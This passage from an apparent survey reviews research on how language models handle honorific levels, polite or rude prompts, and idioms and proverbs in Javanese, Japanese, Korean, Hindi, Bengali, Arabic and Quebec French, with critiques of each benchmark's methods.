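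A user also chooses a level when writing to a model, and that choice might affect how well the model answers. For *LORAXBENCH*, Aji and Cohn (2025) had professional translators put Indonesian test questions into 19 local languages, with both a casual and a formal version for Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. The Javanese versions are in ngoko (casual) and krama (formal), and only 59% of the distinct words in the krama version also occur in the ngoko one. Even the word for "me" changes, from *aku* in ngoko to *kula* in krama.

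The researchers tested about 20 models on six tasks. The table shows the average score on the casual version minus the average on the formal version, so a positive number means models did better with casual language.

| Task | Javanese | Sundanese | Madurese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause or effect | +1.6 | +1.7 | +2.2 |
| Judging whether a statement follows from another | +3.2 | −1.1 | +2.5 |
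| Answering from a passage | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Answering from memory | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Translating into Indonesian | +2.8 | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| Cultural questions | +1.8 | +2.3 | +0.2 |

Models scored higher in casual Javanese (ngoko) than in polite Javanese (krama) in 100 of 124 comparisons. Some small models did much worse in krama. SeaLLMs-7B, for example, fell from 67.2% to 58.1% when answering questions from a passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models in the test, did slightly better in krama on three of the six tasks, although Aji and Cohn describe the advantage of ngoko as consistent across all models and tasks. Gemini's largest difference in either direction was 1.8 points, so a Javanese user of that model would lose little by writing politely.

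Aji and Cohn suggest that models do better in ngoko because people use it more in everyday writing. Farhansyah and colleagues' figures, which put about 89% of Javanese Wikipedia in ngoko and 6% in krama, support this. Sundanese is harder to explain because its Wikipedia is also in the casual register, yet models translated formal Sundanese better. Aji and Cohn suggest this is because Sundanese speakers use their formal register more often than Javanese speakers use theirs, including online, but they did not measure how much formal Sundanese the models were trained on.

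The translations may also be responsible. In one Sundanese pair, the formal version keeps the phrase "his soldiers" from the Indonesian original, while the casual version has only "troops". A model that translates both accurately will score higher on the formal one, because its output will be closer to the original. If the formal translations were generally more literal, the 4.6-point difference would partly reflect the translators' choices. Having the same translator write both versions, with instructions to change only the level, would remove much of this uncertainty.

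### Polite and rude prompts

In *The Honorific Effect*, Sato (2024) kept the question the same and changed how the user addressed the model. In July 2024, Sato asked six models in Japanese to explain the conservation of momentum. The question began with the model's name and a title, from the affectionate *-chan* to the reverent *oshishō-sama* ("honoured master"), or with neither. Each of the 14 versions ran 50 times on each model.

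Sato concludes that honorifics significantly affect the quality of answers, but the study mostly measured the answers' length, similarity to one another and use of physics terms. Addressing the model changed the average length by only 0.34%. The clearest sign of a change in quality was that GPT-3.5 confused conservation of momentum with conservation of energy in 50 answers. This happened most often with *-kun*, a familiar title, and *sensei*, a respectful one, so the errors didn't simply rise or fall with politeness. All the models in the study are now old.

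Work in English has focused on courtesy and insults. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions and found that very rude prompts produced more accurate answers than very polite ones (84.8% against 80.8%), a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test in February 2026, the difference almost disappeared (82.6% and 82.2%; Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). They then extended the work to 570 MMLU questions and three other models. The very polite prompts asked whether the model would "be so kind as to solve the following question", and the very rude ones opened with insults such as "You poor creature".

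| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 80.3% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 72.6% | 70.9% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Ordinary politeness made little difference, but threats to destroy the model lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and Flash Lite's by almost 7. Extreme flattery lowered Flash Lite's score even more, to 60.5%. Some of these losses may come from the scoring method rather than worse reasoning. A program extracted the answer letter from each reply, so a model that responded to the threat instead of giving a letter would presumably have been marked wrong.

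Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threatening prompts, a difference reported as statistically significant. The test compared ten runs on the same 570 questions, so it shows that the effect recurs on those questions but is much weaker evidence that threats would help with others.

Two other studies also found no clear benefit from rude prompts. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in 5. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 88.7% with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones over ten runs.

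These English results are little help in deciding whether a Javanese user should write in ngoko or krama. Changing the level replaces many of the words the model needs to understand, whereas an insult adds a sentence unrelated to the question. Ngoko is also the normal way to address a friend, so there is no reason for a model to treat it as rude.

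## Choosing the honorific that the relationship calls for

People rarely tell a language model which honorific level to use. When they ask it to write to a professor or answer a customer, it can produce every verb form correctly and still choose the wrong one because it misjudges who outranks whom or who belongs to whose group. The Javanese conversations tested this judgement and command of the forms together, so the low scores don't show which one the models lacked.

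A generally polite tone is no substitute for the right honorific. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Gohari Sadr and colleagues in which 84.5% of a model's replies were polite by a standard metric, but only 41.7% were culturally correct.

### How the right verb changes with the listener

In an invented example, Mori's department head, Tanaka, will visit a client at three o'clock. Mori tells a colleague about the visit and then tells the client.

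| Listener | What Mori says | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | *Tanaka-buchō wa sanji ni irasshaimasu* | respectful |
| The client | *Buchō no Tanaka ga sanji ni ukagaimasu* | humble |

Both sentences mean that Tanaka, the department head (*buchō*), will go at three, and both have the polite ending *-masu*. The verb changes because Tanaka counts as part of Mori's own side in front of the client. The title also moves from after the name, where it shows respect, to before the name, where it only states Tanaka's job. If Mori said *irasshaimasu* to the client, every word would be grammatical and polite, but she would be placing her own boss above the client.

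The rule "humble the boss in front of outsiders" also has exceptions. If Tanaka's husband phones the office, Mori goes back to the respectful *irasshaimasu*, even though her husband doesn't work there, because respect for Tanaka is also a courtesy to her family.

### Japanese tests that state the relationship

The first tests of this kind specified who deserved respect. In *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion*, Sekizawa and Yanaka (2023) gave GPT-3 a plain or incorrect sentence with a note such as "The speaker uses honorifics for Tanaka". The model had to correct the verb, for example by changing *itta* ("said") to the respectful *osshatta*. They tested one version of GPT-3 with instructions alone and another fine-tuned on 273 simple examples.

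| Type of sentence | Instructions only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 21.2% | 99.0% |
| Changed word order | 17.4% | 45.2% |
| One clause inside another | 11.5% | 32.6% |
| Indirect speech | 16.8% | 23.1% |
| Direct speech | 10.0% | 29.3% |

The simple test sentences used the same templates and vocabulary as the training examples, so the 99% score shows only that the model had learned those patterns. Sekizawa and Yanaka conclude that the model generalised to complex sentences other than direct speech. That conclusion is generous, since the model got fewer than half of the sentences of each complex type right and did worse on indirect speech than on direct. The version given only instructions usually just made the verb ending polite. It was prompted for a "proper honorific sentence", which could reasonably mean one with a polite verb ending.

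One of the fine-tuned model's errors shows why quotation is hard. The narrator owes respect to Kimura, and both owe respect to Takahashi. Takahashi says, "Kimura is going home." Takahashi doesn't use honorifics for Kimura, so the quoted verb should be the plain *kaeru*. If the narrator reported the remark indirectly, the verb would need to be the respectful *okaeri ni naru*. The model left the respectful form inside the quotation.

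A follow-up study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Japanese Honorifics Based on Contextual Information?* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2024), included GPT-4, added sentences from an existing collection, and also asked models to judge whether an honorific was acceptable. Models still did worse at converting complicated sentences than simple ones. These results are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show whether a model can infer who deserves respect, because the models were told.

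### Scoring a whole email

*JaSocial* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding because the model has to write an entire Japanese email to suit a relationship. It uses 1,200 reference emails from a collection described in *Constructing a Japanese Business Email Corpus Based on Social Situations* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2023), with 200 for each of six relationships: teacher to student, employee to subordinate, student to professor, employee to boss, student to friend, and employee to colleague.

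The researchers labelled every sentence in these emails with its purpose, such as thanking or requesting, and with the honorifics it contains. In one email, a student who has forgotten the homework writes to a friend under the subject line "Homework, help!!!", and all four sentences count as informal. In another, an employee apologises using both humble and polite forms.

Classifiers then analyse the model's email in the same way. They predict the relationship from the text, and calculate what share of the sentences serve each purpose and use each kind of honorific. The program compares these results with the typical profile for the situation. For a student's question to a teacher, that profile has a junior writing to a senior, mostly requests and thanks, and mainly humble forms. Each comparison gives a number from 0 to 1, and the final score is their weighted average:

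score = *w*₁ × relationship match + *w*₂ × purpose match + *w*₃ × honorific match

Suppose the profile calls for humble forms in 60% of sentences and the model uses them in 30%. If the honorific match is 1 minus the difference, it is 0.7. If the other two parts have matches of 1.0 and 0.9 and all three are weighted equally, the email scores 0.87.

This score relies on proportions, so it could miss the mistake in Mori's example. A student who used a humble verb for the professor's visit and a respectful verb for their own would have the same share of each as a student who got both right. The relationship classifier might detect the error, but the reference emails it is trained on probably contain few such errors.

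The full version appeared as *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026), with the labelled emails and the scoring code. The researchers conclude that current models have limited ability to capture cultural nuance. The component scores are more useful to a developer than the total, because a model that misidentifies the relationship needs a different fix from one that identifies it correctly but picks the wrong verb.

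### Translating into Korean with and without a known listener

In Korean, "Have you eaten?" could be *meogeosseo?* to a friend or *deusyeosseoyo?* to a grandmother. A translator who sees only the English sentence has to guess which to use. In *Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics*, Cihlar, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared how translation systems handle sentences given alone and with a stated listener.

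Language models fine-tuned for translation used polite forms more than general-purpose models did, whether or not the listener was stated. Both kinds tended to become more casual when the listener was stated. By contrast, sequence-to-sequence models, an older design built to turn one text into another, produced less polite translations of sentences alone and became more polite when the listener was stated.

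A polite guess is sensible when the listener is unknown, since casual speech to a stranger offends more than polite speech to a friend. It is harder to defend when the system knows the listener is a friend, and the models fine-tuned for translation systematically used polite forms more often than people thought right. The shift towards casual speech suggests that models take some account of the listener. But a model that became more casual with everyone, including grandmothers, would show the same average shift, so accuracy for each relationship is the better measure.

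Information about the reader affects more than verb forms. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compared Japanese translations of English work emails made with a plain prompt, a prompt that described the reader, and a prompt that explained what to adapt. Four of six features, including forms of address and the remarks that soften a request, moved closer to Japanese patterns with each successive prompt.

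### Sympathy that suits the relationship

A relationship also affects how long a reply should be. In 2025, Korean researchers gave 40 native speakers and 13 models twelve situations, such as a father who is happy to be retiring, and asked them to pick the best prewritten reply. The replies ranged from about 9 to 43 words. People generally preferred longer replies between parents and children and shorter ones between friends, especially close friends. Most models chose the longest reply more often than people did.

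Each model received a score for how closely its choices followed people's, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.52, and GPT-4o scored 0.12. Four open models also had versions with further training in Korean.

| Model | Original | Korean version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.09 | 0.11 |
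| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.05 | −0.06 |

The researchers conclude that neither model size nor Korean fine-tuning significantly improved the match. The table supports this for fine-tuning, although the Korean Qwen version's name suggests that it was fine-tuned on Wikipedia questions, which would teach it little about sympathy.

The finding on size is doubtful because the list of models swaps the download addresses of the 3B and 70B Llama models, and does the same for their Korean versions. The error may affect only the list. But if the scores are swapped too, the original 70B model scored 0.29 and the original 3B model 0.09, so the larger Llama models did better. The result for Korean fine-tuning would hold either way.

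The longest reply was also the only one written by an AI, and it always came last among the ready-made options. Models may have chosen it for its style or position, not because they misjudged the relationship. The experiment didn't test honorific levels directly.

### Respect for people in encyclopaedia articles

Mukherjee and colleagues studied whom Hindi and Bengali writers honour by using GPT-4o to label the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language. GPT-4o labelled 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones as using honorific forms.

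In Hindi, about 82% of articles on men used honorifics, compared with 68% of those on women. In Bengali, the figures were 88% and 85%. Malala Yousafzai, for example, gets honorific forms in Bengali but not in Hindi.

Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Its coefficients can be turned into odds ratios, where the odds are the number of honorific articles for every non-honorific one. For men and women in Hindi:

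odds ratio = *e*^(0.45 − (−0.34)) ≈ 2.2

| Comparison | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Famous against infamous | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Native to the culture against foreign | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Reputation had the largest effect of the three, but that estimate is based on only 83 infamous subjects in Hindi and 130 in Bengali. One was R. E. Dyer, the officer responsible for the Jallianwala Bagh massacre. Lord Lytton, a foreigner from Britain, also goes without honorifics in both languages.

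Some of the gender gap in Hindi may not reflect a lack of respect. The regression didn't include profession, and editors may write differently about actors than about judges. Spelling could also contribute, because a respectful feminine verb can differ from the plain one by a single dot (*milīn* and *milī*, "met"), while masculine forms can differ by a whole vowel (*the* and *tha*, "was"). An editor who forgot the dot would make an article about a woman look non-honorific.

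The small gap in Bengali is even less certain, because GPT-4o's labels matched native speakers' on only 85% of a Bengali sample, compared with 93% of a Hindi one. The 15% disagreement rate in Bengali is about the same as the share of Bengali articles that were non-honorific.

### What six models wrote about the same kinds of people

Mukherjee and colleagues then asked six models to write paragraphs about people and other beings with given characteristics. The models either wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, or wrote in English and translated their own text. The table shows the share of paragraphs with honorifics when the prompt included a name.

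| Model | Hindi, written | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written | Bengali, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |

Translation lowered the share in ten of the twelve comparisons. English "he" and "she" don't mark respect, so the model had to add the respect itself and often didn't. A biography that a model translates from English may therefore be less respectful than one it writes directly in Hindi.

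Mukherjee and colleagues consider Qwen the most consistent with Wikipedia, but they swap the Hindi and Bengali Wikipedia figures in their discussion. With the figures corrected, Llama came closest to Wikipedia when writing Hindi about named subjects, and GPT-4o when writing Bengali.

A model can match the overall share of honorifics but use them for different people. In Bengali, GPT-4o was more likely to use honorifics for women than for men with otherwise similar characteristics, while Wikipedia favoured men. Llama and Krutrim-2, an Indian model, also favoured women in both languages, while Gemma, Mistral and Qwen favoured men in both. Nearly all the models used honorifics more for famous than for infamous subjects. Origin had a less consistent effect, as most models favoured native subjects when writing directly but foreign ones when translating.

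When the prompt asked for an invented character instead, the gender difference in Hindi shrank for four of the five models with published results, and for GPT-4o it almost disappeared. So part of the difference for named people may come from who those people are rather than from their gender.

### Whose usage counts as correct

Native speakers don't always agree on the right form. Mukherjee and colleagues asked two speakers of each language which form they would use if they were writing 100 of the articles themselves. Their agreement was 0.75 in Hindi and 0.60 in Bengali, where 1 is complete agreement. When they only had to identify the form that an article used, it was 0.97 and 0.89. A test with a single accepted answer would mark some of these speakers wrong. It would be fairer to ask many speakers and give a model credit in proportion to how many chose the same form.

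Usage also changes. *Fluttering Semi-honorifics* (2025) documents *seolleneun banjondae*, an emerging habit among young Koreans of shifting speech style when they flirt. A rule that every sentence must keep to one speech level, like the one Jeong and colleagues used for car assistants, could mark these shifts as errors.

Some linguists doubt that social roles ever determined the choice of honorific. *Beyond politeness* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied 50 self-introductions on a Japanese gay dating app to see whether writers use polite and plain forms strategically. *A Mixed-Effects Analysis of Addressee Honorifics in Japanese Voice Actor Livestreams* (Xiong and Chen, 2026) found that speakers establish their default style during the interaction. Neither setting is much like an email to a client, where experimenting is riskier, but these studies suggest that a rule based on rank and age will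 describe some conversations badly.

Matching common usage is also a problem when that usage treats groups unequally. For example, a model that matched Hindi Wikipedia perfectly would use honorifics less often for women than for men.

The case for matching usage anyway is that readers judge a text by the norms they know. An honorific for a small child or a mass murderer could sound absurd or offensive, and a translator who made a novel's rude character speak respectfully would change the story. A software company also has no obvious right to reform how people speak Hindi. Users who want to write as their community writes can fairly expect a model to help them.

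The case for equal treatment is that a pattern in usage may not be a norm anyone would defend. Wikipedia's editing policy has no rule on when to use honorifics in these languages, so no editor had to justify using fewer for women. The native speakers preferred honorifics for 81% of the Hindi subjects and 91% of the Bengali ones, slightly more than Wikipedia uses, so a model that used more of them wouldn't necessarily sound foreign. A model that learns the gender gap can repeat it in every biography it drafts, including for users who would have written more respectfully themselves.

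A model can treat people equally without using the same honorific form for everyone. Llama used honorifics in 99.6% of its Bengali paragraphs about named subjects, and so lost most of the distinctions that Bengali honorifics express. A better rule for reference works and news is to let age, office and reputation affect the form where speakers expect them to, but not gender or nationality alone. A tester could check this by changing only the gender in an invented biography and seeing whether the honorifics change. In fiction, translation and private messages, the user's or original author's choice should come first.

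## Idioms, proverbs and other culturally specific expressions

Some expressions can't be understood from their words alone because their meaning depends on knowledge that a community shares. In Quebec French, *attache ta tuque avec de la broche* literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire", but people use it to say "brace yourself". An idiom is a fixed phrase of this kind, and a proverb is a fixed saying that usually gives advice or states a general truth.

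Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* that a model trained only on the standard variety can often infer a dialect's grammar, but that the standard gives little help with idioms because they come from the speakers' own history and culture. The distinction isn't absolute, since some idioms have counterparts in other languages. An English speaker who knows "hold on to your hat" might guess the meaning of the Quebec equivalent, and *When Meaning Isn't Literal* (2026) notes that Hindi, Bengali and Thai all have a version of "walls have ears".

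Understanding an idiom also differs from knowing facts about a culture. The Bengali phrase *baro mashe tero parbon*, "thirteen festivals in twelve months", evokes a love of celebration. A model could list every Bengali festival correctly and still take the phrase literally, as a count of festivals.

### One proverb, three tests

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) gives an Egyptian proverb that translates as "don't sell water in the village of water-sellers", which means that you shouldn't try to outsmart experts. The people who carried water from the Nile used to live together, and newcomers who tried to sell water there found that everyone already had plenty. Someone who knows only the words could easily take the proverb as advice to avoid a crowded market.

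The easiest test is to have the model pick an expression's meaning from a list. In an invented example, the options for a proverb are "don't try to outsmart experts" and "don't sell goods where people already have plenty". A model that reads the proverb literally will choose the second.

Explaining the proverb is harder because the model has no answer options to compare. A model that hasn't learned the meaning may still write a fluent paragraph about supply and demand, and a reader from outside Egypt would have no reason to doubt it.

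The hardest test is using the proverb in a fitting situation. It fits a first-year student telling a surgeon how to hold a scalpel, but not a baker opening a shop on a street full of bakeries. The model also has to judge whether an expression suits the people and the setting. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of *lâcher son fou*, "to let loose and have fun", which suits friends on a Friday night but not a formal meeting.

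Early work mainly tested whether models could pick the right interpretation of an expression. *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023) placed 2,313 proverbs from six languages in short conversations, each with one right and one wrong interpretation.

### Understanding an idiom and using it

Attia and colleagues ran all three tests on 22 models, using Egyptian idioms. In the picking test, the models chose between two explanations of an idiom. In the explaining test, they wrote their own explanation in Arabic, and an LLM judge scored it against a reference from 1 to 5. In the using test, they chose which of two idioms fit a gap in a sentence. The picking and using scores in the table cover the same 150 idioms, and the explaining scores cover 325.

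| Model | Picking | Explaining | Using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3% | 2.93 | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 2.90 | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 93.3% | 2.84 | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7% | 2.11 | 63.3% |
| ALLaM 7B (an Arabic model) | 85.3% | 2.31 | 68.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.7% | 1.74 | 44.0% |
| Average of 22 models | 78.5% | 2.19 | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50% both on picking an idiom's meaning and on choosing the idiom that completes a sentence. The models beat guessing by an average of 28.5 points on the first task but only 14.5, about half as much, on the second. All 22 models picked the right meaning for *ibn haram*, literally "son of sin", but 15 chose the other idiom to complete the sentence. Some may have avoided *ibn haram* because it looks like an insult.

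Differences in the wrong options could explain part of the drop, because GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations without seeing the idiom, whereas an annotator chose each wrong idiom to be plausible. Testing Egyptian speakers on both tests would show whether people also find the gap-filling sentences harder.

The explanations suggest that multiple-choice questions overstate how well models understand idioms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right meaning 95% of the time, but its explanations averaged just under 3, the grade for partial understanding with some inaccuracies. With only two options, a model can sometimes rule out the wrong one without knowing the idiom. The order of the options also affects accuracy. When 17 of the models chose between explanations of Arabic proverbs, they averaged 92% if the right answer came first and 80% if it came second, so Attia and colleagues randomised the order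 in their main tests.

Filling a gap is still an easy way to use an idiom, because the model doesn't have to think of the idiom or write the sentence. The way researchers built the tests gives some evidence about free writing. GPT-4.1 wrote the sentences for the 150 idioms, with the meaning supplied, and an Egyptian speaker changed 77 of them, though some changes were minor. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to write dialogues containing idioms from 18 languages and dialects. Annotators had to rewrite nearly all of its text in Emirati Arabic, Minangkabau (a language of Sumatra) and Yoruba.

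*Chengyu-Bench* (2025) comes closer to everyday writing by asking models to supply a Chinese idiom without options to choose from. Such answers are hard to mark automatically. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), Kim, Shin and colleagues had GPT-4o grade sentences that contained idioms. Its grades correlated with people's at 0.78 when the prompt included the idiom's meaning, but at only 0.11 when it didn't.

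Newer models explain proverbs better, at least in well-documented languages. *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) contains 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, and native speakers rated seven models' explanations of 310 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.70, while three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.24 and 0.31. The models' scores differed little on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference explanation, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 and Mistral 7B scored 0.84.

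Chafik and colleagues also asked the models for a proverb with the same lesson in another language. A good English match for the proverb about the water-sellers would be "don't teach your grandmother to suck eggs". "Carrying coals to Newcastle" has a similar image but a different lesson. The best model, GPT-5.4, gave the expected proverb only 1.4% of the time, but this is a poor measure of the ability because several proverbs can teach the same lesson and the marking accepted only one, word for word.

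### Idioms in a standard language and its dialects

Beauchemin and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a standard variety and a dialect. They collected 4,633 expressions from Quebec French and 4,938 from Metropolitan French, the standard in France, and had 111 models choose the meaning of each from ten definitions. 73 models did significantly better on the Metropolitan expressions, 10 did better on the Quebec ones, and 28 showed no significant difference.

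The two sets are not matched pairs, so the Quebec expressions could simply be harder. Scores from French and Quebec speakers would help settle this, and Beauchemin and colleagues plan to collect them. Some models may also have been trained on the answers, since part of the test came from online collections.

Forty models scored below chance on at least one of the study's two Quebec French tests, one on idioms and the other on single words. Beauchemin and colleagues suggest that training on standard French misleads the models. The answer format is a likelier cause of the lowest scores, some of which were about 4%, compared with 10% for guessing. The prompt asked for the number of the right definition, counting from zero, so a model that counted from one would get nearly every question wrong even if it chose the right definition.

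In Arabic, too, explanations of proverbs in the standard varieties scored higher than those for the regional dialects. In Chafik and colleagues' ratings, explanations for Classical and Modern Standard Arabic averaged 0.62. North African dialects scored lowest, much as Moroccan was the hardest dialect in the exam questions. On *Jawaher* (2025), a collection of proverbs from many Arabic dialects, models translated the proverbs acceptably but struggled to explain the stories behind them and the nuances of each dialect.

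Attia and colleagues also report a gap within Arabic. Models averaged 86.6% when picking the meaning of proverbs and 76.3% for Egyptian idioms. The paper describes the proverbs as Modern Standard Arabic, but they came from *Jawaher* and cover 20 varieties of Arabic. The 10-point gap is therefore mainly between proverbs and idioms, rather than between standard Arabic and dialect. The idioms were also shorter, at about three words compared with five for the proverbs, which gives a model fewer clues to their meaning.

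Models can handle a language's expressions badly even when it has official status and many speakers. Hindi and Kashmiri explanations received the lowest ratings in *WISDOM*. Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on 10,361 Bengali idioms in *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*. No model scored above 50%, while people scored 83.4%.

### Recalling a meaning or working it out

A famous proverb may appear many times in a model's training data alongside an explanation of its meaning. The model can then rely on recall to pass tests that ask it to choose or explain the proverb's meaning. People also learn idioms by heart, so recall is a legitimate way to understand them. But a high score on famous proverbs is weak evidence of how the model will handle a rare proverb, or a familiar one in a new setting.

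Rare expressions are one way to separate recall from understanding. Kim and colleagues gave models all but the last word of an idiom, as in "every cloud has a silver …", and counted the idiom as memorised if the model could finish it. GPT-4o finished 67% of the English idioms and 26% of the Korean ones. Given five possible meanings for each Korean idiom, it chose the right one for 83% of those it had memorised and 73% of the others.

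Attia and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern with proverbs. The models supplied the last word of 75% of the English proverbs but only 11% of the Arabic ones, yet they were only about four points worse at picking the meanings of the Arabic proverbs. Both experiments test memory of the wording, so a model could have learned a proverb's explanation and still fail to complete it, especially in dialects without a fixed spelling.

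Language models can misread an idiom when it is used literally, as in "he kicked the bucket and water ran across the floor". Almheiri and colleagues wrote literal contexts like this wherever an idiom allowed it, and gave models four possible meanings to choose from. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right 97.0% of the time when the idiom was figurative and 35.2% when it was literal. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 40.2%. Much of their success with figurative uses may therefore come from choosing the familiar meaning regardless of context.

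The question was "What does the phrase … mean?", which a model could read as asking for the dictionary meaning regardless of context. Native speakers of nine of the languages, given the same set-up, averaged 94%, so people generally understood the question. The higher of GPT-5.2's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in each language averaged 81%. Some of the Japanese literal options didn't fit their sentences, which may have lowered those scores. Literal uses of idioms are also uncommon in ordinary writing, so users would see this error less often than it occurs in the test.

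The tester can also alter a proverb. "He sold water in the water-sellers' village and came home rich" would mean that someone had beaten the experts at their own trade. A model that only recalls the original proverb's usual meaning would explain the altered version as a warning against trying.

### Names and titles in translation

Names and titles raise a similar problem, because their accepted form in another language often depends on convention. The film *Frozen* is called "Winter Kingdom" in Korean, which a translator could not work out from the English title. The review site Rotten Tomatoes keeps the sound of its English name, while a literal translation would refer to spoiled fruit.

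In *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 13 systems, including GPT-4o, o1 and two older translation programs, on translating 5,082 English texts full of culturally specific names into Korean. Two bilingual annotators, who had each lived in both South Korea and the United States for at least five years, checked 50 translations from each system. They found errors in 459 of the 650 translations and wrong names in 266.

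Not all of these were failures of cultural knowledge. The most common fault, with 308 cases, was an "incorrect response", such as answering a question instead of translating it. The two counts add up to 574, so at least 115 outputs had both faults. Some systems may have got a name wrong because they never attempted the translation.

Translations can score well on common quality measures even when they get names wrong. o1-mini scored 0.92, the highest of any system, on COMET, which predicts how people would rate a whole translation. On a measure that considers only names, it scored 0.33, and the best system, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.48. A name takes up only a few words, so an error in it barely changes the score for the sentence, even if the reader can no longer tell which film the question is about.

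### Whose meaning is in the answer key

Speakers of the same language sometimes disagree about what a proverb means. The Japanese *nasake wa hito no tame narazu* literally means "kindness is not for other people's sake". Dictionaries define it as meaning that kindness eventually comes back to the giver, but many speakers take it to mean that kindness does the other person no good. An answer key based on a dictionary would mark those speakers wrong, along with any model that had learned the proverb from them.

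An idiom's age matters because expressions fall out of use. Attia and colleagues took their idioms and reference explanations from a book published in 1949, and acknowledge that some may be outdated. They tested use on only 150 of the more familiar idioms, which reduces the problem, but they tested explanation on all 325. A younger Egyptian might also get some of those wrong.

When three Egyptian annotators labelled expressions as positive, negative or neutral, they all agreed on 69% of the Egyptian idioms but only 53% of the proverbs from 20 Arabic varieties. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the annotators didn't know proverbs from other countries, but proverbs could also be harder to label in general. Attia and colleagues scored models only on the expressions that all three agreed on, which makes the answer key more reliable but excludes the expressions whose tone is most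 open to dispute.

*ProverbEval* (2024), a test covering Ethiopian languages and English, draws its proverbs from books, websites and volunteers' own knowledge, but excludes those that reinforce gender stereotypes or racial inequality. This is sensible for a public dataset, but it means the test can't show whether a model would recognise such a proverb as an insult.

As with honorifics, a fairer answer key would allow for this disagreement by accepting more than one answer. It would also record each annotator's age and where they grew up. Tests of understanding should keep old-fashioned expressions, because users may need help with a grandparent's letter or an old novel, but tests of use should mark a model down for putting the same expressions into a teenager's text message.

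## Prompting, rewriting and steering a model already trained

A user who gets a poor answer in dialect can change the prompt. A company that runs the model can also rewrite the question before it reaches the model or, if it has access to the model's internals, alter the model's calculations while it runs. These methods leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they are easy to try and undo. Some are meant to reduce wrong answers and others to produce replies in the user's own variety of the language, and a method that does one may not do the other.

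### Stating the level or the rules

Farhansyah and colleagues reran their 160 Javanese conversation scenarios with added guidelines on when to use each honorific level. Seven models wrote lines for two speakers, giving 14 scores, of which four rose, six fell and four stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 55% to 60% for the second speaker, but this was still slightly below the score for writing every line in ngoko. Guidelines on usage do little to help a model that doesn't know the words, such as *rikma* for "hair" in krama alus.

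Models seem to apply grammatical rules better one at a time. To create the conversations in *DialectLLM*, the researchers had language models convert SAE text into other varieties of English. Even the strongest models kept reverting to SAE grammar when prompted not to, so the researchers applied each rule in a separate step. They also found that a misleading example could cause errors. Guidelines from an earlier project illustrated a rule about tense by turning "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum". Models that followed this example dropped time expressions altogether, turning "It rained on Monday" into "It has rained".

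A program can also check the output and make the model try again. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) tested translation from standard Korean into the dialects of Jeolla, Gyeongsang and Jeju. Without help, some models succeeded only 2% of the time, and most of their output was close to standard Korean. In the proposed system, several dialect classifiers examine each attempt and give the model feedback for the next one. Each round adds time and computation, and the classifiers' accuracy limits how good the final text can be.

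### Asking for longer reasoning

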